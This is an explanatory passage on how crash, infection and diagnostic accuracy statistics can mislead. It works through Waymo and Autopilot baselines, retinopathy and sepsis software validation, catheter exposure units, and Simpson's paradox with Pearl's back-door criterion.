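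Adjusting for road type leaves other differences in exposure. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, both of which are riskier than staying in lane. Tesla's five-second window covers only some of these maneuvers. Driver assistance may also be unavailable in rain or snow. Both patterns would make Autopilot look safer than it is. Congestion could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on who uses the system at rush hour.

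Tesla's 43% isn't a fair estimate of Autopilot's effect, and much of it is probably due to freeway driving. Goodall's 10% is an estimate that depends on one choice of severity among several, so it doesn't establish that Autopilot made almost no difference. For the same reason, the other rows don't establish that it was dangerous or highly effective. Tesla could have settled much of this by publishing crashes and miles separately for freeways and other roads.

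### Waymo's matched baselines

Waymo avoids most of these assumptions because it knows where its cars drive and can build a human baseline for the same places. The baseline uses crashes and mileage for human-driven passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the same matching for the first 56.7 million driverless miles.

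The newest figures on Waymo's data hub run to June 2026. The rates in this table are crashes with any reported injury per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
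| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The combined baseline is itself a standardised rate. Goodall adjusted both sides to a national mix, whereas Waymo adjusts the human side to its own mix. If *m* is Waymo's mileage in an area and *h* is the human crash rate there, the expected number of crashes is

*E* = *m*₁*h*₁ + *m*₂*h*₂ + …

For the five areas, this comes to about 1,024 expected injury crashes. Waymo had about 183, or 18% of that number. The comparison estimates what would have happened if average local drivers had covered the same miles, not what would happen if the cars replaced human driving everywhere.

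San Francisco has a large effect on the result. It provides 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes, because its human baseline is high. Without San Francisco, the reduction is still 73%. Waymo's cars in San Francisco have a 90% reduction against that city's baseline, but the reduction would be 66% if they were wrongly compared with Phoenix drivers.

Human drivers' injury rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times their rate in Phoenix, but their rate of airbag crashes is only 1.5 times as high, at 1.93 per million miles compared with 1.32. The reason is unclear. San Francisco may have more collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which often injure someone without setting off an airbag, or its police may record more minor injuries. Differences in recording would inflate Waymo's advantage there. It is somewhat reassuring that Waymo's rate of airbag crashes, which is less open to this problem,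 is still 84% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 77% lower in Phoenix.

### Matching within a city

A county average still mixes busy downtown streets with quiet suburbs. Waymo's passengers mostly go to dense areas, where human drivers crash more often. Since October 2024, Waymo has therefore divided its cities into cells of about half a square mile and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's mileage there.

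This adjustment favours the company. According to Waymo's release notes, the adjustment raised the human baseline by 18% for airbag crashes, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for injury crashes in the data to July 2024. If the last figure still applies, removing the adjustment would lower the current reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 77%. Removing the correction for unreported human crashes as well would lower it to about 66%. The claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than local drivers therefore doesn't depend on either adjustment. Waymo publishes the mileage for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation or try a different one.

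Time of day is harder to match because the traffic data behind the hub's baseline are annual averages, which don't show how many people drive through a cell at 2 a.m. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) combined police records with hourly traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic data company. On surface streets in four counties, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends.

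About 1.5% of human driving takes place overnight. Waymo reports that its fleet drives about four times that share, or roughly 6%, in the same hours. People who drove at the same places and times as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the general population, depending on the outcome. Compared with this baseline, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, with an interval from 77% to 88%. The reduction was 86% for airbag crashes and 90% for serious or fatal ones. Without matching for place and time, the reduction in injury crashes would have been between 69% and 75%.

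Matching for time of day improves the baseline, but the baseline may still be too high at night. Human crash rates are high then partly because some drivers are drunk or exhausted. The higher baseline is fair if a late-night robotaxi replaces a trip by one of these drivers, as it may well do, but too high if it replaces a trip by a sober taxi driver. Waymo calculates that its cars avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., so the night-time baseline affects a large part of the estimated benefit.

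News coverage can make the matching sound more exact than it is. Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, described a comparison with people driving "identical routes during the same timeframe", based on more than 220 million miles. Waymo's hub matches driving by map cell, and a half-square-mile cell can contain both a six-lane road and a quiet side street. Its baseline also doesn't include time of day. The study that did match times covered 127 million miles and compared human crashes from 2023 with Waymo data that ran to September 2025.

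### Freeways need their own baseline

Waymo's hub compares only surface streets because the company has limited freeway mileage. As that mileage grows, the choice of baseline will matter more. Suppose freeways are half as risky per mile as surface streets, and a fleet that is as safe as human drivers on both moves half its driving from surface streets to freeways. Its overall crash rate falls by 25% without any change in how it drives, so it looks 25% safer than human drivers if the baseline still covers only surface streets.

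*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* provides separate freeway baselines to prevent this, and they vary a lot by city. The human rate of freeway crashes with a reported injury ranges from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta, and the fatal freeway crash rate is nearly three times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix. If a fleet in Phoenix had Atlanta's fatal crash rate, it would match the human average under the Atlanta baseline but have nearly three times the human rate under the Phoenix baseline.

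When crashes are rarer, improvements also take longer to prove. Even if automated cars cut fatal freeway crashes by 75%, the researchers calculate that it would take between 0.7 and 1.9 billion freeway miles in one area to show a statistically significant difference. A 25% reduction would take at least 8.4 billion miles. Results for minor crashes will arrive much sooner, but they may not predict results for fatal crashes, because pedestrians account for 1% or less of police-reported freeway crashes and 9% to 21% of fatal ones.

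### What the matching leaves out

Even after these adjustments, the human baseline includes every kind of driver. Waymo says no public data allow a comparable baseline for taxi or human ride-hailing drivers. Weather is partly matched, since neither group drives in much snow in these cities, but the results provide little evidence about safety in snowy places.

Vehicle age is another possible confounder. Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and new cars have better safety equipment. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly tested for this in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with all human-driven cars, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Vehicle age therefore explains only a small part of the difference, at least in claims against the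 party responsible for a crash.

None of these adjustments is possible when a company keeps its mileage private. Jang compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, their share of all crashes goes down. This method can reveal where automated cars have unusual problems, but it cannot show whether they crash less.

Comparing only the shares of different crash types can make an improvement look like a problem. Rear-end collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected for human drivers. But Waymo had 88 of these collisions where the human baseline predicts 169, a reduction of 48%. Their share is higher because other crashes fell much further, with 15 at intersections instead of 404.

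### Per procedure, per patient or per day

A hospital measuring infections from a medical device can choose the unit of exposure. It can divide the number of infections by the number of devices inserted, patients or days the devices stay in place. In an invented example, 1,000 patients receive catheter A and another 1,000 receive catheter B, and every patient needs a catheter for 20 days. Staff replace catheter A every five days and leave catheter B in throughout.

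| | Catheter A | Catheter B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Insertions | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Days of use | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections | 60 | 40 |
| Infections per 100 insertions | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Infections per 100 patients | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Infections per 1,000 days | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The maker of catheter A could truthfully advertise a per-insertion infection rate 62% lower than catheter B's, but a patient who needs 20 days of treatment would still be better off with catheter B. Pieces Technologies' comparison of errors per summary with errors per patient record had the same problem.

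The ranking of real infection figures can also change when patients use devices for different lengths of time. *Nutrition-modulated, subtype-specific risk factors for catheter-related bloodstream infections in hospitalized patients* followed 321 people with intestinal failure, of whom 66 developed a bloodstream infection from a catheter. *Epidemiology and Risk Factors for Nosocomial Infections in Left Ventricular Assist Device* recorded 19 bloodstream infections among 64 people with a mechanical heart pump.

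Per 100 patients, the pump group had 30 infections and the catheter group 21, a rate 44% higher for the pump. Measured per 1,000 days of use, the rates were nearly equal, and the catheter group's was slightly worse, at 7.05 compared with 6.8. The difference shrank because the pump patients had their devices for an average of 44 days in the study, and the catheter patients for 29. Neither measure shows which device is safer, because the two groups have very different illnesses and, with so few infections, the difference per day is well within chance.

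The unit can also change the size of a difference without changing its direction. *Infection risk of peripheral intravenous catheters* combined 18 studies of the short catheters that hospitals use for ordinary drips, and found 6 bloodstream infections among 14,606 catheters, or 0.12 per 1,000 days. The intestinal failure patients had about 500 times as many infections per patient as there were per short catheter, but only 59 times as many per day. The difference is smaller per day because the short catheters stay in for only about three and a half days on average. Much of the remaining 59-fold difference probably reflects how ill the intestinal failure patients were.

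Days of use seem the fairest unit when the risk builds up over time, as it does with many infections, but they are a poor unit when most of the risk comes from the procedure. If inserting a device injures 1% of patients and nothing happens afterwards, leaving it in for ten days instead of five halves the injury rate per day without preventing any injuries. A manufacturer could report the lower rate as an improvement. The rate per procedure is more informative for complications of insertion, and a patient choosing between whole courses of treatment needs the rate per patient.

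Researchers often lack the data to tell whether a higher rate of harm reflects greater risk or longer exposure. *Central venous access device adverse events in pediatric patients with cancer* pooled studies of children who were treated through a tube into a large vein. Blood clots were most common with implanted ports, which sit under the skin, affecting 37% of 121 devices. No study had reported days of use by type of device, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether ports caused more clots per day or had stayed in longer.

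## Figures drawn from easier conditions

Standardisation can correct for a shortage of difficult cases in a product's record, but only if the record includes some. A fleet that has never driven in heavy rain has no crash rate for those conditions that an analyst could reweight.

Suppose people crash once per million miles in clear weather and five times per million in heavy rain, and do 5% of their driving in heavy rain. An automated system has crashed 100 times in 100 million miles, all in clear weather. For the ordinary mix of weather, the rates are:

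- People: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 crashes per million miles
- System: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × *r*, where *r* is 0 crashes divided by 0 miles

If *r* is 5, the system is exactly as safe as people. If *r* is 20, the system's overall crash rate is 1.95, more than 60% higher than theirs. The record is consistent with either value, and another billion miles in clear weather wouldn't change that. The company could still report a rate of 1.0 against a human average of 1.2, or 17% fewer crashes, even though the system has only matched human drivers in clear weather.

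### How difficult miles drop out

A driverless system works only within an operating domain that its developer sets, such as certain streets or certain weather. Until the end of 2024, Waymo's domain for driverless cars excluded freeways, where human drivers in the same areas had 22% of their police-reported crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data. The 68% reduction they found comes from a fair comparison on other roads, but it does not show how the cars would perform on freeways.

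With driver assistance, the driver also decides where to use the system. Many people presumably switch it on for a quiet stretch and off before a complicated junction. Maps don't record these choices, so a subgroup can include plenty of miles and still leave out the hardest moments of driving. Goodall gives the example of drivers who switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway. Standardising by road type can't add those maneuvers back into Autopilot's record.

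Some systems also hand control back to the driver when glare or rain interferes with their sensors. These difficult miles then count as manual driving, which makes the baseline look worse. In an example with the same rates as above, owners of cars with the system drive 200 million miles, 10 million of them in heavy rain. They use the system for half of the clear-weather miles, and it hands control back for all the miles in heavy rain.

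| | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 95 | 95 | 1.00 |
| Manual, clear weather | 95 | 95 | 1.00 |
| Manual, heavy rain | 10 | 50 | 5.00 |
| All manual | 105 | 145 | 1.38 |

The system appears to crash 28% less often than manual driving, although it makes no difference to anyone's safety. The example also favors the system by assuming that a driver who suddenly has to take over in the rain copes as well as one who was driving all along.

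### Slow roads in Waymo's crash record

Teoh and colleagues list the conditions in which the crashes they compared took place. Freeways are missing from both columns.

| Condition | Waymo, driverless (64 crashes) | Human drivers (901,525 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 25 mph or less | 48% | 8% |
| 30–40 mph | 45% | 31% |
| 45 mph | 6% | 18% |
| Above 45 mph | 0% | 20% |
| Speed limit unknown | 0% | 24% |
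| Dark | 41% | 27% |
| Wet road | 3% | 5% |

Waymo's larger share of crashes on the slowest roads doesn't establish that it drove on easier roads. Unknown speed limits don't explain the gap, because even if all the human crashes with unknown speed limits happened on the slowest roads, the human share would be only 31%. But a share of crashes depends on both the miles driven on a type of road and the crash rate there, so without the miles, a difference in either could explain the gap.

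If Waymo drove the same mix of roads as people, about 15 of the 203 crashes expected at the human rate would have been on the slowest roads. It had 31 there, which would make it twice as dangerous as people on those roads and 82% safer everywhere else. If people instead crash equally often per mile on all these roads, and Waymo is 68% safer on every one of them, then it must have done 48% of its driving on the slowest roads, compared with 8% for people. This second scenario seems much closer to the truth, since Waymo's passengers mostly travel in dense parts of cities. But Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit to confirm it, and they warn against reading the table's percentages as relative risks.

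Slow roads have more pedestrians and parked cars, so they aren't necessarily easy either, though their crashes tend to be milder. Among the 736 incidents from all companies, the researchers judged 18% of those on roads with limits of 25 mph or less serious enough to report to the police, compared with 29% of those on roads with limits of 30 to 45 mph. The share was 44% on roads with limits above 45 mph, but only 16 incidents happened there.

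The absence of Waymo crashes on roads above 45 mph is more informative. If Waymo had driven the same mix of roads as humans and reduced crashes by the same proportion on each, 12 or 13 of its 64 crashes would be expected on these roads, and chance is very unlikely to explain having none. Waymo either drove very little on them or was extraordinarily good at avoiding crashes there. The first is the safer assumption, so the 68% reduction is weak evidence about safety on fast roads.

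Some evidence suggests that Waymo's advantage doesn't depend on easy driving conditions. A larger share of its crashes than of human crashes happens in the dark, so it does drive at night. In a 2017 study of Google's self-driving car programme, Waymo's predecessor, Teoh and Kidd found a 64% lower crash rate, and the study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found a 55% lower rate. If easy streets had produced the reduction, it should have shrunk as the company moved into new cities. However, the studies used different methods, and none of them includes driverless freeway driving.

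### Photographs that software cannot read

Medical studies often exclude hard cases before calculating accuracy. For example, screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and software can pick out the patients who need a specialist. Some photographs are too blurred or dark to judge, and a study can leave them out.

Cases that a system can't grade may be a large part of the total. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) evaluated ARDA, a Google system, on images from 4,537 patients. The software couldn't grade 20.9% of them for retinopathy, while human experts couldn't grade 13.1%.

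The unreadable images aren't a random sample. In another Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders found unreadable had cataracts, which cloud the lens. The software declined to grade only 4 of the 686 eyes in the study, so it gave a result for at least 46 of the 50 that the graders couldn't read. A low rate of unreadable images is therefore not always a good sign.

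A hypothetical clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. The software can't read the images of 200 people, including 30 of the 100 with disease. Among the other 800, it catches 63 of the 70 people with disease and correctly clears 657 of the 730 without it.

| Treatment of unreadable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 63 ÷ 70 = 90% | 657 ÷ 730 = 90% |
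| Counted as "no disease" | 63 ÷ 100 = 63% | 827 ÷ 900 = 92% |
| Counted as referrals | 93 ÷ 100 = 93% | 657 ÷ 900 = 73% |

If the clinic sends home the patients whose images are unreadable, sensitivity is 63%, but leaving those images out makes it appear to be 90%. If the clinic refers all of those patients, the software misses only seven people, but 243 healthy people also get an appointment. The right row depends on what the clinic does with these patients.

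Published studies differ in how they treat unreadable images. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), from Liberia, assessed accuracy only among participants with readable images. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues, 2023) lists several studies that counted an unreadable image as a referral. Two products can therefore have the same advertised sensitivity even if unreadable images were counted differently for each.

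### Independent tests of retinopathy software

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 American veterans, without excluding poor-quality images. According to Lu, Rajesh and colleagues, in *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems*, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. The least sensitive algorithm missed about half the patients it should have referred. Sensitivity was between 83% and 100% in the studies that Cleland and colleagues tabulated, though those studies mostly tested other products.

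The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reported that the algorithms performed worse than claimed. Image quality is a plausible reason, but the veterans in the study may also have differed from the patients in the companies' own tests.

A newer and larger test in London had better results. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight systems with the final human grade on all 202,886 consecutive screening visits over two years. The companies had not trained their software on these images and could not see the grades. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, while the screening programme requires more than 85% from its human graders.

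The London researchers counted unreadable images and technical failures as positive, because a person would then look at them. That suits software meant only to remove low-risk patients from the queue, but it raises both sensitivity and the number of false alarms. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, so the worst of them would save graders much less work. The programme also dilates patients' pupils before taking photographs, which makes clear images easier to get.

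Participation was voluntary, and only 8 of the 25 invited companies took part. These included three of the five companies in the American test. The other two, Airdoc and Retina-AI Health, were invited but did not take part. They may have had ordinary commercial reasons, but the London range still covers only companies that volunteered, not the whole market. A smaller test in Tanzania had the same limitation. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* began with 26 systems, but only four met the criteria, agreed to take part and allowed open publication.

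### Patients whose diagnosis is already clear

A developer can also raise its score without changing its software by testing only on obvious cases. In London, even the least sensitive system caught 95.8% of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. For milder retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, the lowest figure was 79.5%.

The problem is worse when a test compares people who definitely have a disease with healthy people. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies of software that detects Parkinson's disease from voices, walking, brain scans and other data, and found a median accuracy of 95.3%. Specialists diagnose the disease correctly in only about 80 to 84% of cases, so the software looks far better than a neurologist.

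The studies used people whom doctors had already diagnosed, usually alongside healthy volunteers. Specialists, however, have to judge people whose early tremor could have several causes, and a second opinion would be most useful for these patients. The studies also normally scored the software against a clinician's diagnosis, so an accuracy of 95% means that the software agreed with doctors 95% of the time. It can't show that the software was right when the doctors were wrong.

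### Warnings that arrive after treatment

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, can kill within hours or days, so early warning is valuable. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that continually updates each patient's sepsis risk score. Researchers usually grade such models by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

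Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others found an AUROC of 0.63 in nearly 40,000 hospital stays, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those alerts were for people who had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

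Much of the disagreement was about timing. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

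*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of timing by scoring one model three ways on the same 77,582 hospital stays.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% |

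In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had shown signs of suspicion before the patient met the criteria, by ordering antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the illness.

The bottom row may be too harsh a test, because earlier predictions are based on less information and a lactate test doesn't prove that a doctor suspected sepsis. But when Kamran and colleagues used only orders for antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, the AUROC was 0.55, which is still close to guessing, at the stage when a warning would be most useful.

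### The newer sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and broadly supported the company's figures. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own three sites. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, the range was 0.80 to 0.90. The first version performed worse than the second at every site.

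Some hard cases are still missing. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. They therefore had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases depending on the site. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at 60% sensitivity, but this applies only to the remaining patients:

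- Lowest exclusion rate (Emory): 0.60 × (1 − 0.098) = 54% of all sepsis cases
- Highest exclusion rate (Michigan): 0.60 × (1 − 0.301) = 42% of all sepsis cases

The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, and the researchers disclose it. But a hospital that wants to know how many septic patients will trigger a useful alert needs the lower figures.

The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it didn't count patients with untreated sepsis as cases. A warning system could help these patients most, but the study doesn't measure how well the model detects them.

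The mix of cases also helps explain why the results varied so much. The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. It did worse at the two specialist centres, where more patients developed sepsis during their stay, which earlier research had found harder to predict. A company could therefore improve its validation results without falsifying data by choosing hospitals with easier cases.

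### What happens at new sites

External validation is the usual way to find out whether a result depends on easy test cases, but it remains rare in some fields. Only 20 of the 264 Parkinson's studies that Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed tested their software on a different group of people, site or dataset. Performance fell in eight of the ten studies where they could compare results on the original and new data. They selected mainly well-cited papers, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

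Two of Epic's older products performed worse in external validation than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) found a combined AUROC of 0.65 for the first sepsis model, well below Epic's range. For a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, the combined AUROC was 0.70, slightly below Epic's figure of 0.73.

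Performance can also improve. One retinopathy system described in *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* had an AUROC of 0.936 in its main test and between 0.889 and 0.983 in ten external datasets. The second sepsis model exceeded Epic's range at two of the four health systems. But each hospital had first adjusted that model using data from its own past patients, so the result doesn't show how it would perform without that adjustment.

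How demanding an external test is depends on which patients it includes. Cleland and colleagues found 43 external validations, of which 31 named the software or its developer. Sixteen of those 31 had declared conflicts of interest, and the developer had funded nine. These ties give readers a reason to check who chose the patients and what happened to the unreadable images, though they don't make the results false.

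### When a limited domain is a good defence

Companies can reply that avoiding difficult conditions is a safety measure. A robotaxi that stays out of snow won't crash in snow, and software that rejects blurred photographs won't misgrade them. A company can honestly publish a figure from limited conditions if it states what those conditions were.

This is a good defence of Waymo's early freeway exclusion. The company controlled where its cars went, no passenger had to take over driving at an on-ramp, and Teoh and colleagues also excluded freeways from the human driving data. The defence would no longer hold if the company used the same figure to promote freeway trips.

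Whether an accuracy figure for medical software can reasonably exclude patients the software can't assess depends on what happens to those patients. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (2025) reports that two retinopathy systems could not analyse 5.7% and 7.8% of patients because of missing images. Withholding an automated result protects these patients if they promptly see a specialist, but if they go home without an appointment, the accuracy figure leaves out people whom the screening programme has failed.

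The defence is weakest for driver assistance that hands back control, because the car's owner still has to drive through the rain. A claim of "28% fewer crashes with the system on" could be accurate and clearly labelled, but a buyer could not learn from it whether the car is safer to own. To show that, the company would have to calculate the crash rate over all miles driven in cars with the system, including those after it hands back control, and compare it with the rate for similar cars without the system. In the invented example, the owners had 240 crashes in 200 million miles, or 1.2 per million, the same rate they would have had without the system.

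## When totals and subgroups disagree

In the invented heavy-rain example, splitting the miles by whether the system was on created a false advantage, and the total for all miles gave the right answer. With other data, the total is misleading and the split corrects it. The extreme case is *Simpson's paradox*, in which one option does better than another in every subgroup but worse when the subgroups are combined. It is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about such disagreements in 1951.

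The paradox is possible because a total rate is a weighted average. Suppose that every case is either easy or hard, and that easy cases make up a share *p* of option A's cases and a share *q* of option B's:

- Total rate for A = *p* × A's rate in easy cases + (1 − *p*) × A's rate in hard cases
- Total rate for B = *q* × B's rate in easy cases + (1 − *q*) × B's rate in hard cases

If *p* and *q* are equal, an option that is better in both kinds of case is also better in total. If they differ, an option with mostly easy cases can have the better total despite being worse in both. But B can't have the better total if A does better in its hard cases than B does in its easy ones.

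The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a survey in which only 12% of university students recognised that a ranking can hold in both subgroups but not in the total.

### Kidney stones

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) reported results for 350 patients who had open surgery and 350 who had a keyhole operation. A treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. The keyhole operation had the higher success rate overall, but open surgery had the higher rate for both small and large stones.

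| | Open surgery | Keyhole removal |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the open surgery patients had them, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients:

- Open surgery: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%
- Keyhole removal: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%

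Standardising both operations to the mix of all 700 patients, 51% of whom had small stones, gives 83% for open surgery and 78% for keyhole removal, which reverses the order of the unadjusted totals.

The data are more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence about surgery. The standardised difference is about 5 percentage points in favour of open surgery, but the approximate 95% interval runs from 1 point in favour of keyhole removal to 12 points in favour of open surgery. The patients may also have differed in ways other than stone size.

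### Worse on both kinds of road

The same thing can happen with driver assistance. In this invented example, people drive 100 million miles with a system switched on and 100 million without it.

| | Assisted: crashes / million miles | Rate | Manual: crashes / million miles | Rate | Assisted compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 45 / 90 | 0.50 | 12 / 30 | 0.40 | 25% higher |
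| City | 20 / 10 | 2.00 | 105 / 70 | 1.50 | 33% higher |
| Total | 65 / 100 | 0.65 | 117 / 100 | 1.17 | 44% lower |

A company could truthfully advertise 44% fewer crashes per mile even though the crash rate is higher with the system on both kinds of road. At the manual rates, the assisted miles would have produced 90 × 0.4 + 10 × 1.5 = 51 crashes. Easier roads account for the fall from 117 to 51, and the system added 14 crashes.

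A significance test would not reveal the problem. If these were real data, the 95% interval for the total would be 25% to 59% fewer crashes, which looks convincing. The intervals for highway and city driving would both include zero difference, because each is based on fewer crashes. Someone who trusted only significant results would therefore keep the misleading figure and discard the two useful ones.

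Complete reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which they occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated datasets. But companies' data aren't random, because people tend to use driver assistance on the easiest roads. A total can also exaggerate an advantage without reversing it. Under Goodall's assumptions, Autopilot's average advantage was about 10% on freeways and 10% on other roads, but 43% when the two were combined.

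### Waymo's 68%, city by city

Teoh and colleagues combined crashes and miles from four cities and calculated that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. The mix of cities could have distorted that figure, because Phoenix and San Francisco account for 89% of Waymo's miles but only 55% of the human miles.

The expected counts below are a new calculation from the study's city figures, included as a check. Each one is the human crash rate in a city multiplied by Waymo's mileage there.

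| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Expected Waymo crashes | Actual Waymo crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 4.63 | 130.7 | 31 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 2.40 | 38.4 | 25 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 4.01 | 20.7 | 6 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.48 | 1.9 | 2 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | | 191.8 | 64 | 67% lower |

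Reweighting the human crash rates to match Waymo's mix of cities gives a 67% reduction, so the 68% figure barely changes. For injury crashes, the same calculation gives 69 expected crashes against 14 observed, a reduction of 80% instead of 81%. Weighting both the human and Waymo rates by where people drive, instead of where Waymo does, gives a 68% reduction for all crashes.

The mix makes so little difference because its effects mostly cancel out. Waymo drove disproportionately in Phoenix, where the human crash rate was highest, but also in San Francisco, where it was lowest.

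Matching by year as well as city raises the expected count to 206 and the reduction to 69%. This calculation uses the 2024 human mileage, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may contain an error because the mileage changed sharply in Phoenix and San Francisco. Using the 2023 human rates for those two cities in 2024 brings the reduction back to 67%.

Waymo's rate ratio was 0.65 in San Francisco and 0.24 in Phoenix, a larger difference than chance would explain. But this doesn't establish that the cars drove worse in San Francisco. Arizona's lower reporting threshold adds minor crashes to the human rate in Phoenix. The San Francisco baseline covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. If the surrounding areas have fewer crashes per mile, the baseline is too low for Waymo's driving.

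Waymo's data, which cover a narrower area and count injuries, show San Francisco with the highest rate of the five cities for human drivers. The ranking of cities therefore depends on which areas and crashes the analyst includes.

### When to trust the total

Subgroup figures aren't always the right ones to use, but they are in a hypothetical drug trial from *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013). In the trial, 50% of patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among men, 60% recover with the drug and 70% without it. Among women, the figures are 20% and 30%. The drug lowers the chance of recovery for both sexes, but the total makes it look helpful because men recover more often whether or not they take it, and most of the patients who took it were men.

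The same numbers could describe patients whose blood pressure was low after treatment instead of men, and patients whose blood pressure was high instead of women. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, it moves more of the treated patients into the group that recovers more often. Splitting the patients by blood pressure hides that benefit, so the total is right and the drug helps. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which figure to use. *Causal inference*, a review of a book on the subject, describes a similar pair of examples in which only the name of one variable changes.

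Pearl's rule for deciding, called the back-door criterion, has two parts:

- The product must not affect the factor used to form the subgroups.
- Comparing like with like on that factor must remove every misleading link between use of the product and the outcome.

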